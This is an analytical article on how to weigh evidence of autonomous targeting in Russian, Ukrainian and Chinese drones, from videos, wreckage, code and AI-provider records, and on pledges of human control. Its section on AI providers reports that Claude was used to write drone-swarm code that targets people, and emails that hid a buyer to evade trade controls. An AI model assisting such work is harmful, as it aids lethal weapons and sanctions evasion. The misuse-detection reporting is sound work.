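In a 2023 article for RAS-NSA, a Canadian research network, Anna Nadibaidze of the University of Southern Denmark describes how Russia used parades, exercises and publicity from Syria to present its army as modern. State media gave particular attention to the Uran-9 ground robot. A parade would not have revealed the weaknesses that Bendett described to Breaking Defense in 2021. He said combat in Syria showed that the robot was lightly armored and hard to keep supplied.

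Those faults have nothing to do with the robot's software. The evidence against its advertised autonomy is that operators controlled it remotely in all its public tests. Russia was promoting the robot and would probably have released footage of an unaided attack if it had any. Bendett added that every supposedly autonomous Russian ground robot and drone at the time worked under constant human supervision. Weeks later, in May 2021, Defense Minister Sergei Shoigu announced serial production of robots "capable of fighting on their own."

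Russian officials made similar claims about a later robot, the Marker. State media reported that it had patrolled the Vostochny spaceport in a "fully autonomous" navigation mode. In January 2023 Dmitry Rogozin, a former head of the Russian space agency, said that four Markers would go to Ukraine for testing and would automatically detect and target Abrams and Leopard tanks. A patrol is evidence that a robot can navigate a site, but not that it can distinguish a Leopard from other vehicles. Ukraine had not received either tank at the time, so there could be no footage of a Marker attacking one there.

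Photographs from March 2022 showed that Russia had used a KUB-BLA loitering munition in Kyiv. The photographs were genuine, but people read too much into them. Some press reports left out WIRED's caveat that autonomous use was unconfirmed. A photograph of a KUB-BLA lying in a street is strong evidence that Russia launched it, but almost no evidence of whether a person or the drone's software chose its target, because the drone would look the same in both cases.

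Nadibaidze, like Allen of CSIS, concludes that a person selects the KUB-BLA's target and the drone flies itself there. Allen points out that heat-seeking missiles such as the Stinger have done something similar for decades without modern AI. He also quotes an unnamed Russian military source who told the news agency RIA Novosti that Russian drones "will receive" a digital catalog of images of NATO equipment so they can identify it automatically. The future tense suggests they did not have it yet. But the source was talking about reconnaissance and reconnaissance-strike drones, so the remark is only indirect evidence about the KUB-BLA.

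A 2021 United Nations report caused a similar dispute by saying that Kargu-2 loitering munitions had attacked targets in Libya "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition." The wording could describe either a drone that chose its own targets or one that a person had locked on to a target before the link ended.

The Lancet-3 videos are more informative because they show the operator's screen. Defence Blog's *Ukraine raises concerns over AI-powered “Lancet” drone* describes a video from October 18, 2023 that shows an attack on what appeared to be a rocket launcher near Toretsk. The operator holds the object inside a large square. A green border then closes around it, the message "target acquired" appears, and the crosshair stays on the object until impact. Russian Telegram channels said the drone was a newer model, but Defence Blog judged from the footage that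 it was probably an ordinary Lancet. The Ukrainian outlet Defense Express thought Russia might have upgraded the mass-produced version through software alone.

Software needs some form of object recognition to keep a square around a moving vehicle, so the many people who took the display as proof of AI were right in a narrow sense. But the operator had first put the vehicle in the square, so the video is evidence of terminal guidance at most, and even that is uncertain. Breaking Defense's *The revolution that wasn’t* notes that video alone cannot show whether the software was guiding the drone or only highlighting the target for a human pilot.

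A filmed failure is better evidence than a filmed hit of whether software or an operator was steering. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Stepanenko 2025), a report for the Institute for the Study of War in Washington, describes combat footage published in late January 2024 in which a Lancet-3 locked on to an armored vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. An operator who could see the vehicle clearly would seldom aim at debris, but tracking software can mistakenly switch from one part of an image to another. The swerve therefore suggests that the software was steering and was unreliable, although a mechanical fault or operator error could also explain it. A single failure also doesn't show how often the lock-on failed.

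In mid-February the journalist David Hambling noticed that Lancet videos from the previous two weeks or so no longer showed the box or the message. He concluded that Russia had introduced the software too early and withdrawn it. Three drone experts, including Bendett, told Breaking Defense that this was probably right. But the Russians might have hidden the display to keep it from Ukrainian engineers, in which case the software could still have been running. One of the three, Alexander Kott, a former chief scientist at the US Army Research Laboratory, said he had seen no independent confirmation and doubted any could exist.

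Ukrainian claims have the same weaknesses. Ukraine's Saker Scout drone could supposedly find and attack targets by itself, but Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security told Breaking Defense that she was "definitely on the skeptical side." In May 2025 a Ukrainian startup reported that its GOGOL-M, a large drone that carries two smaller attack drones, had flown its first autonomous missions against Russian targets. Stepanenko judged that the GOGOL-M's effectiveness and autonomy were still unclear, and that neither side was yet using AI drones at scale. For later Russian drones such as the V2U and the Molniya, investigators can examine wreckage as well as video.

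### The Atlas drone swarm

On March 25, 2026, China's state broadcaster, CCTV, showed what it called the first full-process demonstration of Atlas, a drone swarm system from the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC). The system has a launch vehicle called Swarm-2, a command vehicle and a support vehicle. CCTV's *China-Drone Swarm Operations System* (2026) includes a shot list for the 79-second video, so readers can compare the claims with the footage.

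| What CCTV claimed | What the shots showed |
|---|---|
| Atlas picked out a command vehicle from three similar-looking targets by itself | A screen with a designated target, while an engineer said that the swarm had "autonomously identified" it |
| The drones locked on in flight and struck precisely | A drone striking the target |
| One Swarm-2 carries 48 drones and launches one every three seconds | A Swarm-2 launching drones |
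| One operator can control up to 96 drones | An operator at work, drones flying, a swarm on a screen and an animation of a swarm |

The video is good evidence that the launcher works and that at least one drone hit a target at a test range. It cannot include a full launch in real time, because launching 48 drones at one every three seconds takes 141 seconds, which is longer than the whole video. CCTV must have cut or sped up the footage of a full launch, or never shown one.

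Picking the right vehicle out of three is also weak evidence of capability, because a system that guessed at random would succeed a third of the time. If CCTV filmed a single unrehearsed attempt, a perfect system would be three times as likely to succeed as a guessing one, a likelihood ratio of 3. If the crew could make five attempts and broadcast the best, the guessing system would have an 87 percent chance of at least one success, and the ratio would fall to about 1.15. In its account, CCTV doesn't report how many attempts were made or whether the software had trained on pictures of those same three vehicles in that same field.

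The video also does not show who chose the target. According to CCTV, Atlas identified the command vehicle before it opened the launcher and sent out the swarm. If so, the attacking drones may only have homed in on an object that the operator or other parts of the system had already chosen. The engineer then announced, "Next, we will carry out an autonomous strike." He may have been waiting for a person to approve the target, or just narrating. The footage could look the same if an operator had marked the vehicle on a screen and pressed a button.

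The claim about 96 drones depends on what "control" means. One operator can run a civilian light show with hundreds of drones because they follow preprogrammed routes. In January 2026 CCTV had reported a test by the PLA's National University of Defense Technology in which a single soldier could supposedly control more than 200 drones, with algorithms dividing reconnaissance, diversion and strike tasks among them. The broadcasts do not show that the university's swarm was twice as capable as CETC's, since a soldier who launches 200 drones on fixed routes may be doing less than one who redirects 20 under jamming. Morris, Gao and Cheng (2026), in *PLA Watch*, thought it more noteworthy that the PLA had added drone warfare to its annual training requirements. This addition is better evidence that ordinary units are preparing to use drones, though not necessarily these swarms.

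Outside analysts drew fairly favorable conclusions about Atlas, but they were working from Chinese state media. Army Recognition's *China's New Atlas Drone Swarm System Demonstrates How Algorithm-Driven Warfare Becomes Operational* (2026) argued that the demonstration was a better sign of combat intent than a static display because it joined reconnaissance, launch and strike in one sequence. That is a reasonable judgment about intent, but one run at a test range is not enough to support the word "operational" in the headline.

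Hosford (2026), in *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion*, considered CETC's claim about 96 drones alongside its engineers' statements that the drones could finish a mission "with zero signal." He wrote that claims of breakthroughs in China's civilian sector added "some credibility." Those claims do make the technology more plausible, but they too come from developers describing their own work. SlashGear's *China's New Drone Swarm System Allegedly Controls Over 90 Aircraft* said that Atlas "allegedly controlled everything on its own," even though the broadcast included an operator. Its use of "allegedly" was still more careful than much of the KUB-BLA coverage.

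The most useful criticism came from CETC, whose Intelligent Technology Research Institute warned in a September 2026 article that a swarm that looks impressive may not be effective in combat. *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (Liang, 2026) reports that the institute also complained of duplicated projects and excessive hype in the industry. The institute said that swarms still needed to get better at perceiving small targets against cluttered backgrounds, and that developers were still exploring how swarms should adapt their tactics to an opponent. It also listed resistance to jamming among the priorities for further work, which seems at odds with the engineers' confidence about "zero signal."

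The same article says that Chinese swarms can already recover by themselves from lost communications and see through camouflage. The admissions deserve more weight than these boasts, though a developer that asks for more research and demonstrations may want funding for them. DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, called it an open question which country would first get swarms working outside the lab.

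### What exercises and foreign crews add

Footage of an exercise is better evidence when it shows a failure and enough detail to check. In one drill, a brigade of the PLA's 77th Group Army fired anti-aircraft guns at a small drone swarm. Kadidal, Pandey and Pardhi, in *Chinese drill against UAV swarm yields limited success*, counted nine gun vehicles and at least 11 or 12 commercial-type drones in CCTV's footage. CCTV reported that the guns destroyed only 40 percent of the swarm, which would be about five drones. CCTV would have left that figure out if it had wanted only to impress viewers. But the figure comes from one drill against a few commercial drones, and a real attacker might send hundreds.

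In October 2026 CCTV showed a brigade of the 75th Group Army using lasers and microwaves to disrupt a drone swarm, then interceptor drones, and finally guns against the remaining drones (Feng, 2026, *China's state television airs rare footage of PLA anti-drone laser, microwave equipment*). This sequence is good evidence of how the brigade plans to fight a swarm, but it does not show how often the weapons succeed.

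Outsiders can also mistake the scale of an exercise. Yang (2026) writes in *What China's Recent Military Surge Was—and Wasn't* that the Chinese military activity in the Western Pacific that made headlines in October and November 2026 was probably several overlapping operations, not a single coordinated exercise. An analyst who took all those ships and aircraft for one operation might have wrongly credited the PLA, or its command software, with coordinating them.

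*Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman 2026), a CSIS report published in November, is the fullest recent study of how the PLA performs. The title refers to the habits of a military that has not fought a major war for decades. The report draws on interviews with military operators from the United States, Australia, India, Japan, the Philippines and Taiwan who had dealt directly with the PLA. These operators can see mistakes that Beijing leaves out of state videos.

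They conclude that the PLA could have serious trouble with "dynamic targeting," meaning quickly finding, attacking and assessing unplanned targets. *China's military suffers from 'peace disease' despite massive spending on weapons* (Ma, 2026) reports that observers told them the Chinese air force is far better at hitting stationary targets than moving ones. This is relevant to AI because finding moving targets is one of the main jobs armies want recognition software to do. If the air force regularly used such software and it worked well, the weakness would probably be smaller. But poor training or slow commanders could produce the same weakness even with excellent software.

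The report also gives reasons to distrust the PLA's own exercises, which are often scripted, predictable or too easy. Chinese studies have dismissed heavily scripted pilot training as "nanny-style." According to Ma, the report also describes a culture in which one mistake can end a career. An officer in that culture has little reason to give a new AI system a test it might fail. Jones and colleagues list falsified proficiency reports among the possible effects of corruption, so even the PLA's internal test results may be too favorable.

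The report offers little evidence about AI. It lists AI as a field in which China is investing heavily, but none of the six weaknesses at the start of its findings is specifically about AI. Interviews with foreign crews could add little. A Japanese pilot who sees a Chinese fighter turn toward him can't tell whether software recommended the turn. Chinese crews don't fire in peacetime encounters, so software for selecting targets leaves no visible result. The PLA may also keep its best systems switched off when foreigners are nearby.

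Most of the operators interviewed did not want to be named, so readers cannot weigh their experience or motives, and all come from places that regard the PLA as a possible opponent. The report deliberately focuses on weaknesses because its authors thought other studies dwelt too much on Chinese strengths. It also says that every military, including the American one, would face serious problems in a war with a major power. The report is therefore better evidence of particular weaknesses in the PLA than of overall weakness.

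### Questions to ask of a recording

According to its one-sentence caption, China Military Online's short video *When Drones Swoop* (August 2026) shows PLA Army drones conducting reconnaissance and a strike against an "unidentified" unmanned boat.

An analyst should check who released a video. The PLA's own news site published this one, and it would be unlikely to post a miss. Footage that leaked, or that the target's side released, would have been selected differently. Ukrainian soldiers, for example, have more reason to publish footage of a Lancet that missed than of one that destroyed their launcher. An analyst should also find out whether several copies of a video come from the same original.

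The page credits a video editor, so the publisher may have cut relevant footage. The caption doesn't give the place, date or number of attempts, or indicate whether the boat was a practice target whose position the crew already knew. The most important missing footage is often the minute before the attack, when a person may have marked the target. With a longer recording, an analyst can look for jumps in the clock, shadows or weather that suggest the editor joined several runs together.

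The boat video is no evidence that software chose the target. Pilots have flown drones into boats by remote control, and the footage would look the same. A recording would be much stronger evidence of autonomous target selection if outside observers switched off the operator's radio after launch, moved the targets, added decoys, and filmed every run without a break.

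## Recovered hardware, code and AI-service logs

Video seldom shows whether a pilot was steering a drone, but engineers who recover the wreck may be able to tell whether remote control was possible. They can look for an antenna, identify the computer and, if the memory survived, read the software. Ukrainian engineers have examined several Russian weapons in this way. A strike on the city of Zaporizhzhia on July 6, 2026 produced some of the strongest public evidence of autonomous target selection.

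### The Zaporizhzhia strike

The drone was a Molniya, a small, mass-produced Russian fixed-wing aircraft. It was flying toward a gas station but failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. The explosion killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

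Most public information about the strike comes from a New York Times investigation published on August 24. Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators told the newspaper that people had programmed the drone to fly to that gas station, and that its software then picked the exact object to hit, probably propane tanks. Meduza, a Russian news site in exile, summarizes their evidence in *NYT* (2026).

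The drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. The antennas could have broken off in crashes, but this is less likely because some of the AI-equipped drones failed to explode and stayed largely intact, and Ukraine had found similar wreckage before July 6. A more plausible alternative is that a pilot steered the drones through a cable. Russian forces were flying Molniyas on fiber-optic cables near Lyman, in eastern Ukraine, in September 2025, according to the Institute for the Study of War (ISW). Russian bloggers gave ranges of 20 and 40 kilometers. But such a drone trails its cable from a spool, and Meduza's summary mentions neither, though investigators would be unlikely to overlook them. The drones might also have lacked antennas because they were flying to programmed coordinates without selecting targets themselves.

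Air defense officials said the drone flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. This is strong evidence against ordinary remote control, because a pilot who steers by radio needs live video from the drone. But it is equally consistent with control by cable, a programmed route or autonomous target selection. The lack of transmissions and the missing antennas are also not independent evidence, since a drone without an antenna can't transmit. The officials' account is useful mainly because they observed the attacking group itself, while some of the wreckage came from other attacks.

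Investigators also found Nvidia Jetson Orin modules in the drones. Such a module is weak evidence by itself, but it is stronger evidence in a drone with no antenna or cable, because nobody on the ground could have seen the camera's pictures and only software could have used them. Navigation alone would also have needed less computing power. The Molfar Intelligence Institute's November 2026 study with AIN reports that a Raspberry Pi 4, a small hobby computer, is enough to navigate by camera. Russia already uses such a navigation module, Susanin, in the Molniya. Such a board costs about $100, according to Kryzhanivska (2026) in *Ukraine Drone Brief*. A workshop that pays several hundred dollars for a Jetson probably wants more than navigation, though it may just use whatever its suppliers can deliver.

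The module held images of the terrain, which a drone can compare with its camera's view to stay on course without satellite navigation. These images would be there whether or not the drone chose its own targets, so they are not evidence that it did. They also raise the possibility that the drone carried a picture of the gas station and flew at whatever matched it, in which case a person would have chosen the target and the software would only have found it.

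The code is much harder to explain in that way. The experts who read it said it showed what kinds of objects the drone had learned to recognize and attack. These included gas station infrastructure, according to Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026). A drone that flies to fixed coordinates, or matches one stored picture, does not need a general ability to recognize propane tanks.

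The order of the discoveries slightly strengthens the Ukrainian case, because the code could have proved the initial suspicion wrong. ZN.ua's *Повністю автономний дрон-вбивця випробувано в Україні* ("Fully autonomous killer drone tested in Ukraine", 2026) reports that commanders first suspected autonomy because of the missing antennas and the Nvidia modules, and that the later investigation supported them. But investigators who already expect autonomy may interpret an ambiguous program as autonomous.

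All these findings come from Ukrainian officials and experts, who are on one side of the war. They showed reporters the wrecks of two other drones, and the reporters photographed the Nvidia module in each, but the fatal drone's wreckage does not appear in the article. Nvidia examined the photographs and confirmed only that they showed its module, which is not evidence of what software the modules ran. The accounts differ on which modules the experts read. Meduza mentions the module from the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia, while Tom's Hardware mentions modules from the attack and from intact test drones. If the clearest code came from the test drones, the conclusions about the fatal drone depend partly on it having carried the same software.

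Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous targeting system killing civilians. She knows the subject well, but she was judging the same evidence, so her opinion is not a second source. The many news reports that retell the New York Times article are not second sources either.

### Was the drone "fully autonomous"?

Ruberry and several other writers called the drone "fully autonomous," although people had sent it to a particular gas station. Whether it selected its own target depends on what those people specified, which Militarnyi describes as "an area or target." If they specified the gas station as the target and the software only chose which part of it to hit, the drone did something close to terminal guidance. If they specified an area and the drone would have attacked any propane tank there, it selected its target autonomously.

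The reported facts fit autonomous target selection better, because the tanks were separate objects that nobody had marked. The code could settle the question if it showed how far from the programmed point the drone would search and what it would do if it found two tanks or none. *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone* (Dubow, 2026), an opinion article, opens by stating that the drone "determined targets on its own," which is a stronger claim than the Ukrainian investigators made.

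The deaths are also not evidence that the targeting worked. The flight failed as a test of the weapon because the drone never reached the tanks, and the belief that it was heading for them rests largely on the code and the drone's route.

There is less evidence that Russia has fielded the system. Ukraine says Russia has been testing AI-equipped Molniyas in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. Militarnyi's *Russians Used Claude to Develop Software for Drone Swarms* (2026) reports that preliminary information links them to the 50th Varyag Unmanned Systems Brigade, which works with Russia's Rubicon drone center. That would fit a trial by a specialized unit better than regular supply to ordinary units.

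Kryzhanivska reports that on December 2 Russia struck Kyiv with drones that use "an autonomous guidance system," which could mean only navigation. She also cites the analyst Ivan Luzghin, who counted 60 to 65 jet-powered drones sent against Kyiv in daylight within 48 hours and thinks Russia was using the city to calibrate its AI guidance. The idea is reasonable, because cameras work better in daylight and Russia gives up some effectiveness by not attacking at night. But Luzghin also mentions psychological pressure on civilians, which alone could explain the timing.

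Ukraine's former defense minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said its forces were testing similar weapons in Crimea, with AI systems that select targets independently. His admission deserves some weight because it exposes Ukraine to criticism. But he provided no hardware or code for outsiders to examine, so the published evidence about how the Ukrainian drones work is weaker than the evidence about the Molniya.

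### Why the code matters more than the chip

Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio expert who inspects downed drones and advises President Volodymyr Zelensky, says Russian drones run version 5 of YOLO, a widely used program for recognizing objects. YOLO draws a box around each object it recognizes in a camera frame and labels it with a class name and a confidence score, such as "truck, 0.83." Other software on the drone could then show the boxes to a pilot and wait for the pilot to choose a target, or it could steer toward the highest-scoring truck and set off the warhead.

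The same Jetson module can run either version. Even a list of class names does not fully distinguish them, because a program that helps a pilot spot targets would need the same list. The decisive evidence is the code that determines what the drone does after it recognizes something. Public accounts of the Zaporizhzhia code describe what the drone could recognize in more detail than they describe those instructions.

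The class names are still informative. Freely available YOLO models can recognize people, cars and trains, so finding "car" in a drone may mean only that its developers started with a free model. Those models have no class for propane tanks or battle tanks, so somebody had to collect and label pictures of them, which suggests a purpose. Beskrestnov says he has found the names "tank," "car," "railway" and "locomotive" in Russian drones, according to RT's *«Такие технологии Россия применяет давно»* ("Russia has long used such technologies", 2026).

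RT, a Russian state outlet, readily reported the Ukrainian official Beskrestnov's admission that Russia was ahead. It took his words from a Ukrainian news site, so its article is not a Russian confirmation of them. The admission embarrasses Ukraine, but Beskrestnov may want his government to spend more on AI drones.

Beskrestnov added that most of the data he recovers is encrypted. The readable modules may come from early trials in which developers did not use encryption. So if engineers publish no target-selecting code from another drone, that is very weak evidence that the drone has none. Russia can also encrypt the data on the next batch of Molniyas, so this kind of evidence may become scarcer as the weapons become more common.

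He also reports that the storage drives in the V2U, a Russian drone, have grown from 128 gigabytes to as much as 4 terabytes, which he takes as a sign that its neural networks are growing. But a YOLO version 5 model takes up less than one gigabyte, so most of the extra space more likely holds terrain images. If so, the larger drives are evidence that the drone can navigate over a wider area, but not that it is better at choosing targets.

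Engineers can also copy readable software to another Jetson, feed it recorded footage with no operator present, and see whether it orders an attack, which they can't test from video of the weapon. They could count how often it mistakes a water tank for a propane tank, which would be direct evidence of the weapon's reliability. The results would be more convincing if a laboratory outside Ukraine reproduced them.

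Hardware can also refute a maker's claims. The Russian company Kronshtadt promoted its large Orion drone as progressing toward autonomy. Ukrainian specialists who examined recovered Orions found no advanced onboard computer of the kind AI processing typically needs, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*. This is good evidence that those Orions could not choose their own targets by sight. It is much weaker evidence against Kronshtadt's other claims, because the company said some of its AI was in the operator's ground workstation.

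### The same module in other weapons

Engineers have found the Jetson Orin in at least four types of Russian weapon. The rest of the evidence differs a good deal:

| Weapon | What engineers reported finding with the Jetson | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Molniya, 2026 | A camera, terrain images and readable class names, but no antenna | What exactly operators specify before launch, and how many units have it |
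| V2U, 2025 | A camera, a storage drive, and a modem through which a pilot can steer | Whether a pilot or the software chose the targets in actual attacks |
| Shahed variant, 2025 | A camera and a video guidance system | Which jobs the software does |
| S-71M Monokhrom, 2026 | Parts of a seeker that detects radar signals | Whether the missile uses AI at all |

Ukrainian military intelligence published its examination of the V2U in June 2025 and said the drone's key feature was its ability to "autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence" (Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). The parts do not prove this. Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone* describes a modem-router with a SIM card from a Ukrainian mobile operator. A pilot can use this connection to fly the drone manually, according to Long War Journal's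 *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). The V2U may well choose targets with or without this connection, but its hardware allows human control, which the Molniya's appears to rule out.

The best-known V2U attack has the same problem. Beskrestnov reported that seven V2Us struck the village of Velykyi Burluk in May 2025. He said they had apparently detected vehicles near a branch of Nova Poshta, a parcel company, and people at a market. The drones formed a circle before diving, and their wings were painted in colors that he thought helped them recognize one another. Long War Journal suggests that if the drones did choose civilian targets themselves, their software may have been unable to tell civilian vehicles from military ones. Its developers might also have programmed it to attack civilian vehicles, since soldiers on both sides use them.

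Beskrestnov said in a later interview that Russian developers had taught a neural network what Nova Poshta looks like, which makes deliberate programming more plausible. But he seems to have been describing Molniya drones, and a pilot watching a video feed over the mobile network could have picked out the vehicles in Velykyi Burluk.

The evidence for widespread use of the V2U is better. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* cites a May 2025 post in which Beskrestnov estimated that the drone made 30 to 50 flights a day in three areas of the front. If that rate lasted for a month, Russia would have used 900 to 1,500 drones, far more than a handful of prototypes. The estimate comes from one expert, though a well-placed one. It supports the claim that Russia had fielded the V2U, but not that the drones generally chose their own targets.

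The chip in the Shahed variant does not establish how the drone used AI. Militarnyi writes that the drone's Jetson compared objects in the camera's view with stored models for "terminal guidance or automatic target selection," which are two different claims. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, reported in 2025 that the use of AI to change course or dodge air defenses in real time remained unconfirmed, even though Ukrainian intelligence had listed 97 foreign-made parts from the drone.

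Ukrainian intelligence said only that the Jetson module found in the Monokhrom, an air-launched cruise missile, "may indicate that artificial intelligence technologies are being implemented in the missile" (quoted in Levytska, 2026, *Ukrainian intelligence identifies AI module in new Russian missile*). Others made stronger claims without new evidence. OECD's *Nvidia AI Microcomputer Found in New Russian Missile* (2026), a partly AI-generated database entry that does not represent the organization's official views, states that the module "strongly implies AI use." By November, Militarnyi was including the Monokhrom among weapons "equipped with machine vision and artificial intelligence capabilities."

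The Monokhrom missile's passive radar seeker may matter more for target selection than its Jetson computer. ArmyInform's *Nvidia Jetson Microcomputer Found in Russia’s New Monokhrom Missile* (2026) reports that the 35 electronic components identified by Ukrainian intelligence include parts of such a seeker, and that Russia has also begun fitting these seekers to drones so that they can find and strike air defenses. Such a seeker lets a weapon home in on an enemy radar's signals, as the Israeli Harpy does. If crews launch the Monokhrom into an area to attack whatever radar it detects, it selects its own targets, even if the Jetson only helps it navigate.

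### The Molfar study of Russian developers

Wreckage rarely shows who wrote the software. The Molfar study starts with the developers instead. It reports that in 2023 Aleksei Florov, a co-founder of the drone maker Albatros, told the Russian Defense Ministry about talks with Stanislav Ashmanov's team on a guidance system for small attack drones. It also discusses Dmitry Gavrilov, a researcher at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology, who spoke in 2022 about drone cameras and navigation without GPS. His name later appeared on patents for recognizing military equipment, finding objects from images and guiding aircraft.

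This is good evidence that Russian developers have wanted such weapons for years and that some had relevant skills, but it doesn't connect Gavrilov's methods to the drone in Zaporizhzhia. To make that connection, engineers would have to find a distinctive method from one of his patents in a recovered module, and even then another team might have copied the method.

The study also shows how little computing power some of these tasks require. Russia's Kh-101 cruise missile uses an Intel 386, a processor from the 1980s, to compare the ground below with stored images. A weapon may therefore be able to match terrain without a modern AI module, and finding such a module does not show that terrain matching required it.

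Molfar argues that existing hardware and software already allow a drone to search for, choose and attack a target without an operator. The Zaporizhzhia code supports this, but evidence that Russia could build such weapons does not show how many it has built. Molfar also argues that large numbers of cheap drones would make up for a 25 percent error rate in their software, a figure it uses as an illustration and did not measure on any Russian weapon.

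### What AI providers can see

Engineers can usually read a weapon's software only after someone has launched the weapon, but companies that sell access to AI models sometimes see such software while its developers are still writing it. Customers' requests go to the company's computers, where the company can keep and examine them. If the customer uses a coding tool, the records may also include the customer's program and its test results.

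Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September by the American company that makes the Claude models, describes six weapons-related cases. Three were in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. The most relevant are:

| Case | What Anthropic reported seeing | What the records did not establish |
|---|---|---|
| Russian drone swarm | Code for coordinating drones, steering them to targets and setting off warheads, with tests on real circuit boards | Whether the Russian state paid for it, or whether any unit received it |
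| Chinese electronic warfare | About 16 software modules, revised through 12 versions, for jamming radars and ranking targets | Whether the PLA uses the software, or how accurate it is |
| Chinese anti-torpedo system | A draft specification, parts of the control software and a proposal of more than 200 pages | Which organization was behind it, or whether anyone built the weapon |

The Russian team called its project "DronDoc" or "Serafim" and began work on it in mid-May 2026. It trained image-recognition software on Ukrainian combat footage, sorted objects into "enemy" and "friendly," and put Russian systems on a list to be spared. According to Anthropic, the onboard model could select targets and order detonation without human involvement. One target class was "person." A class with that name could have come with a free model, as "car" could in the Molniya, but here the software could also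 order an attack on anything in that class. Together, these two facts are strong evidence that the developers intended the software to attack people.

The tests on real boards show that the project had moved past the design stage. In such tests, developers load software onto the board and feed it simulated flight data. A successful run shows that the program works on that board with that data, but not that the drone can fly or find a soldier in a wood. Anthropic's account does not show that the swarm ever flew.

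Team members claimed to have money from the Russian Defense Ministry and two state technology funds. Anthropic could not verify this and judged the team to be freelancers with ties to a regional university, not a state entity. Eight of their nine accounts contained only ordinary freelance work. Freelancers have a reason to exaggerate their official backing, so the claim is weak evidence of state funding. Both projects were active in May, but that alone does not link the team to the Zaporizhzhia drones.

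The Chinese electronic warfare software was a decision support system that estimated what enemy radars could detect and proposed which targets to suppress first. Partway through the project, the user changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including air bases and a command bunker. Anthropic linked the user to Chinese research institutions, including the PLA Academy of Military Sciences. The scenario is good evidence of the kind of war the user had in mind. It does not show that commanders had adopted the software or planned to attack those targets, since military researchers routinely model wars that nobody has ordered.

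People also lie to AI models. The user in the anti-torpedo case posed as a manufacturer in the American defense sector, but Anthropic judged that the proposal was for the Chinese navy. Still, users who want working code have to reveal a lot about what it should do. In the other Russian case, a procurement manager used Claude to write emails that hid the final buyer from suppliers, and to write briefings for a director that openly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls. A customs record would probably have shown only what the suppliers were meant to believe.

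These records can also show failures that a maker would leave out of a promotional video. The group in Yemen test-fired a guided rocket and returned to Claude within hours to work out what had gone wrong.

Outsiders have reason to treat Anthropic's findings much as they would those of a Ukrainian laboratory. The company has not published the full conversations, so readers have to trust its selection and interpretation. It has an interest in showing that it catches dangerous users, although the report also shows that its safeguards did not stop all of them in time. Anthropic writes that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. Readers cannot tell from six cases chosen this way how common weapons work is among Anthropic's users, or whether Chinese developers do more of it than Russian ones. The cases also leave out everyone who used another company's model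 or hid the purpose of the work well enough to avoid detection.

### Why Russia leaves more evidence than China

Russian drones crash in Ukraine every day, sometimes without exploding, and Ukrainian engineers have good reason to take them apart and publish the results. China is not fighting a comparable war, so its adversaries' engineers get few chances to examine a PLA drone's memory. They can study Chinese weapons that other countries have bought and lost, but export versions may have different software. Russia's V2U drone contains many Chinese parts, including its motor, batteries and laser sensor. Engineers can learn from these parts what Chinese factories sell, but not what the PLA's own drones can do.

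The greater number of Russian finds therefore does not show that Russia is ahead of China. But the war may give Russia a real advantage. In October 2026 Militarnyi's *Russia Gives Drone Developers Access to a Large Video Dataset* reported that the Russian Defense Ministry had built a service to share data on the use of drones in combat with drone developers. Flights that leave wrecks for Ukrainian engineers can also supply Russian developers with training images.

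AI providers' records do not depend on combat, so they are one of the few sources that can show Chinese weapons software during development. But Chinese developers can run capable open-weight models on their own computers, where no foreign provider can monitor their use. The researcher who built the electronic warfare software was already doing this with a second model, on an internal network that Anthropic did not control.

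## Pledges of human control

Governments also make promises about military AI, usually that people will stay in control of it. Such promises are easy to make. A government shows restraint when it does something that others can check and that a careless government would be unlikely to do, such as scrapping a weapon or publishing the results of a failed test.

A promise can still help outsiders if it is specific enough to check. For example, if Russia promised that a person would approve the target of every drone strike, Ukrainian engineers could check that promise against the radio links and code of the drones they recover. They could not do the same with a promise to use AI "responsibly", because it does not specify how a drone must work.

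### Who joined and who refused

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. Governments that join say they will check that their military AI is lawful, test it rigorously and be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. The declaration is not legally binding and does not ban any weapons. By late 2024, 58 states had joined, but China and Russia had not.

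A series of summits on responsible military AI, known as REAIM, has produced other non-binding texts. About 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed a "call to action" in The Hague in February 2023. About as many endorsed a more detailed "blueprint" in Seoul in September 2024, but China declined. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 states present signed, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

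In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was important, but it covers only the decision itself, not the software that might detect a missile launch or advise a president. If a president had ten minutes to act on an AI system's false alarm, a human would still be making the decision, as the statement requires. Outsiders also have no way to check whether either country is following it.

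The UN General Assembly voted on three related resolutions in December 2025, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The table lists them alongside the other texts.

| Text | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Joined | Did not join | Did not join |
| The Hague summit, February 2023 | Joined | Joined | Not invited |
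| Seoul summit, September 2024 | Joined | Declined | Did not join |
| Nuclear statement, November 2024 | Joined | Joined | Not involved |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2025 (164 for, 6 against, 7 abstaining) | Against | Abstained | Against |
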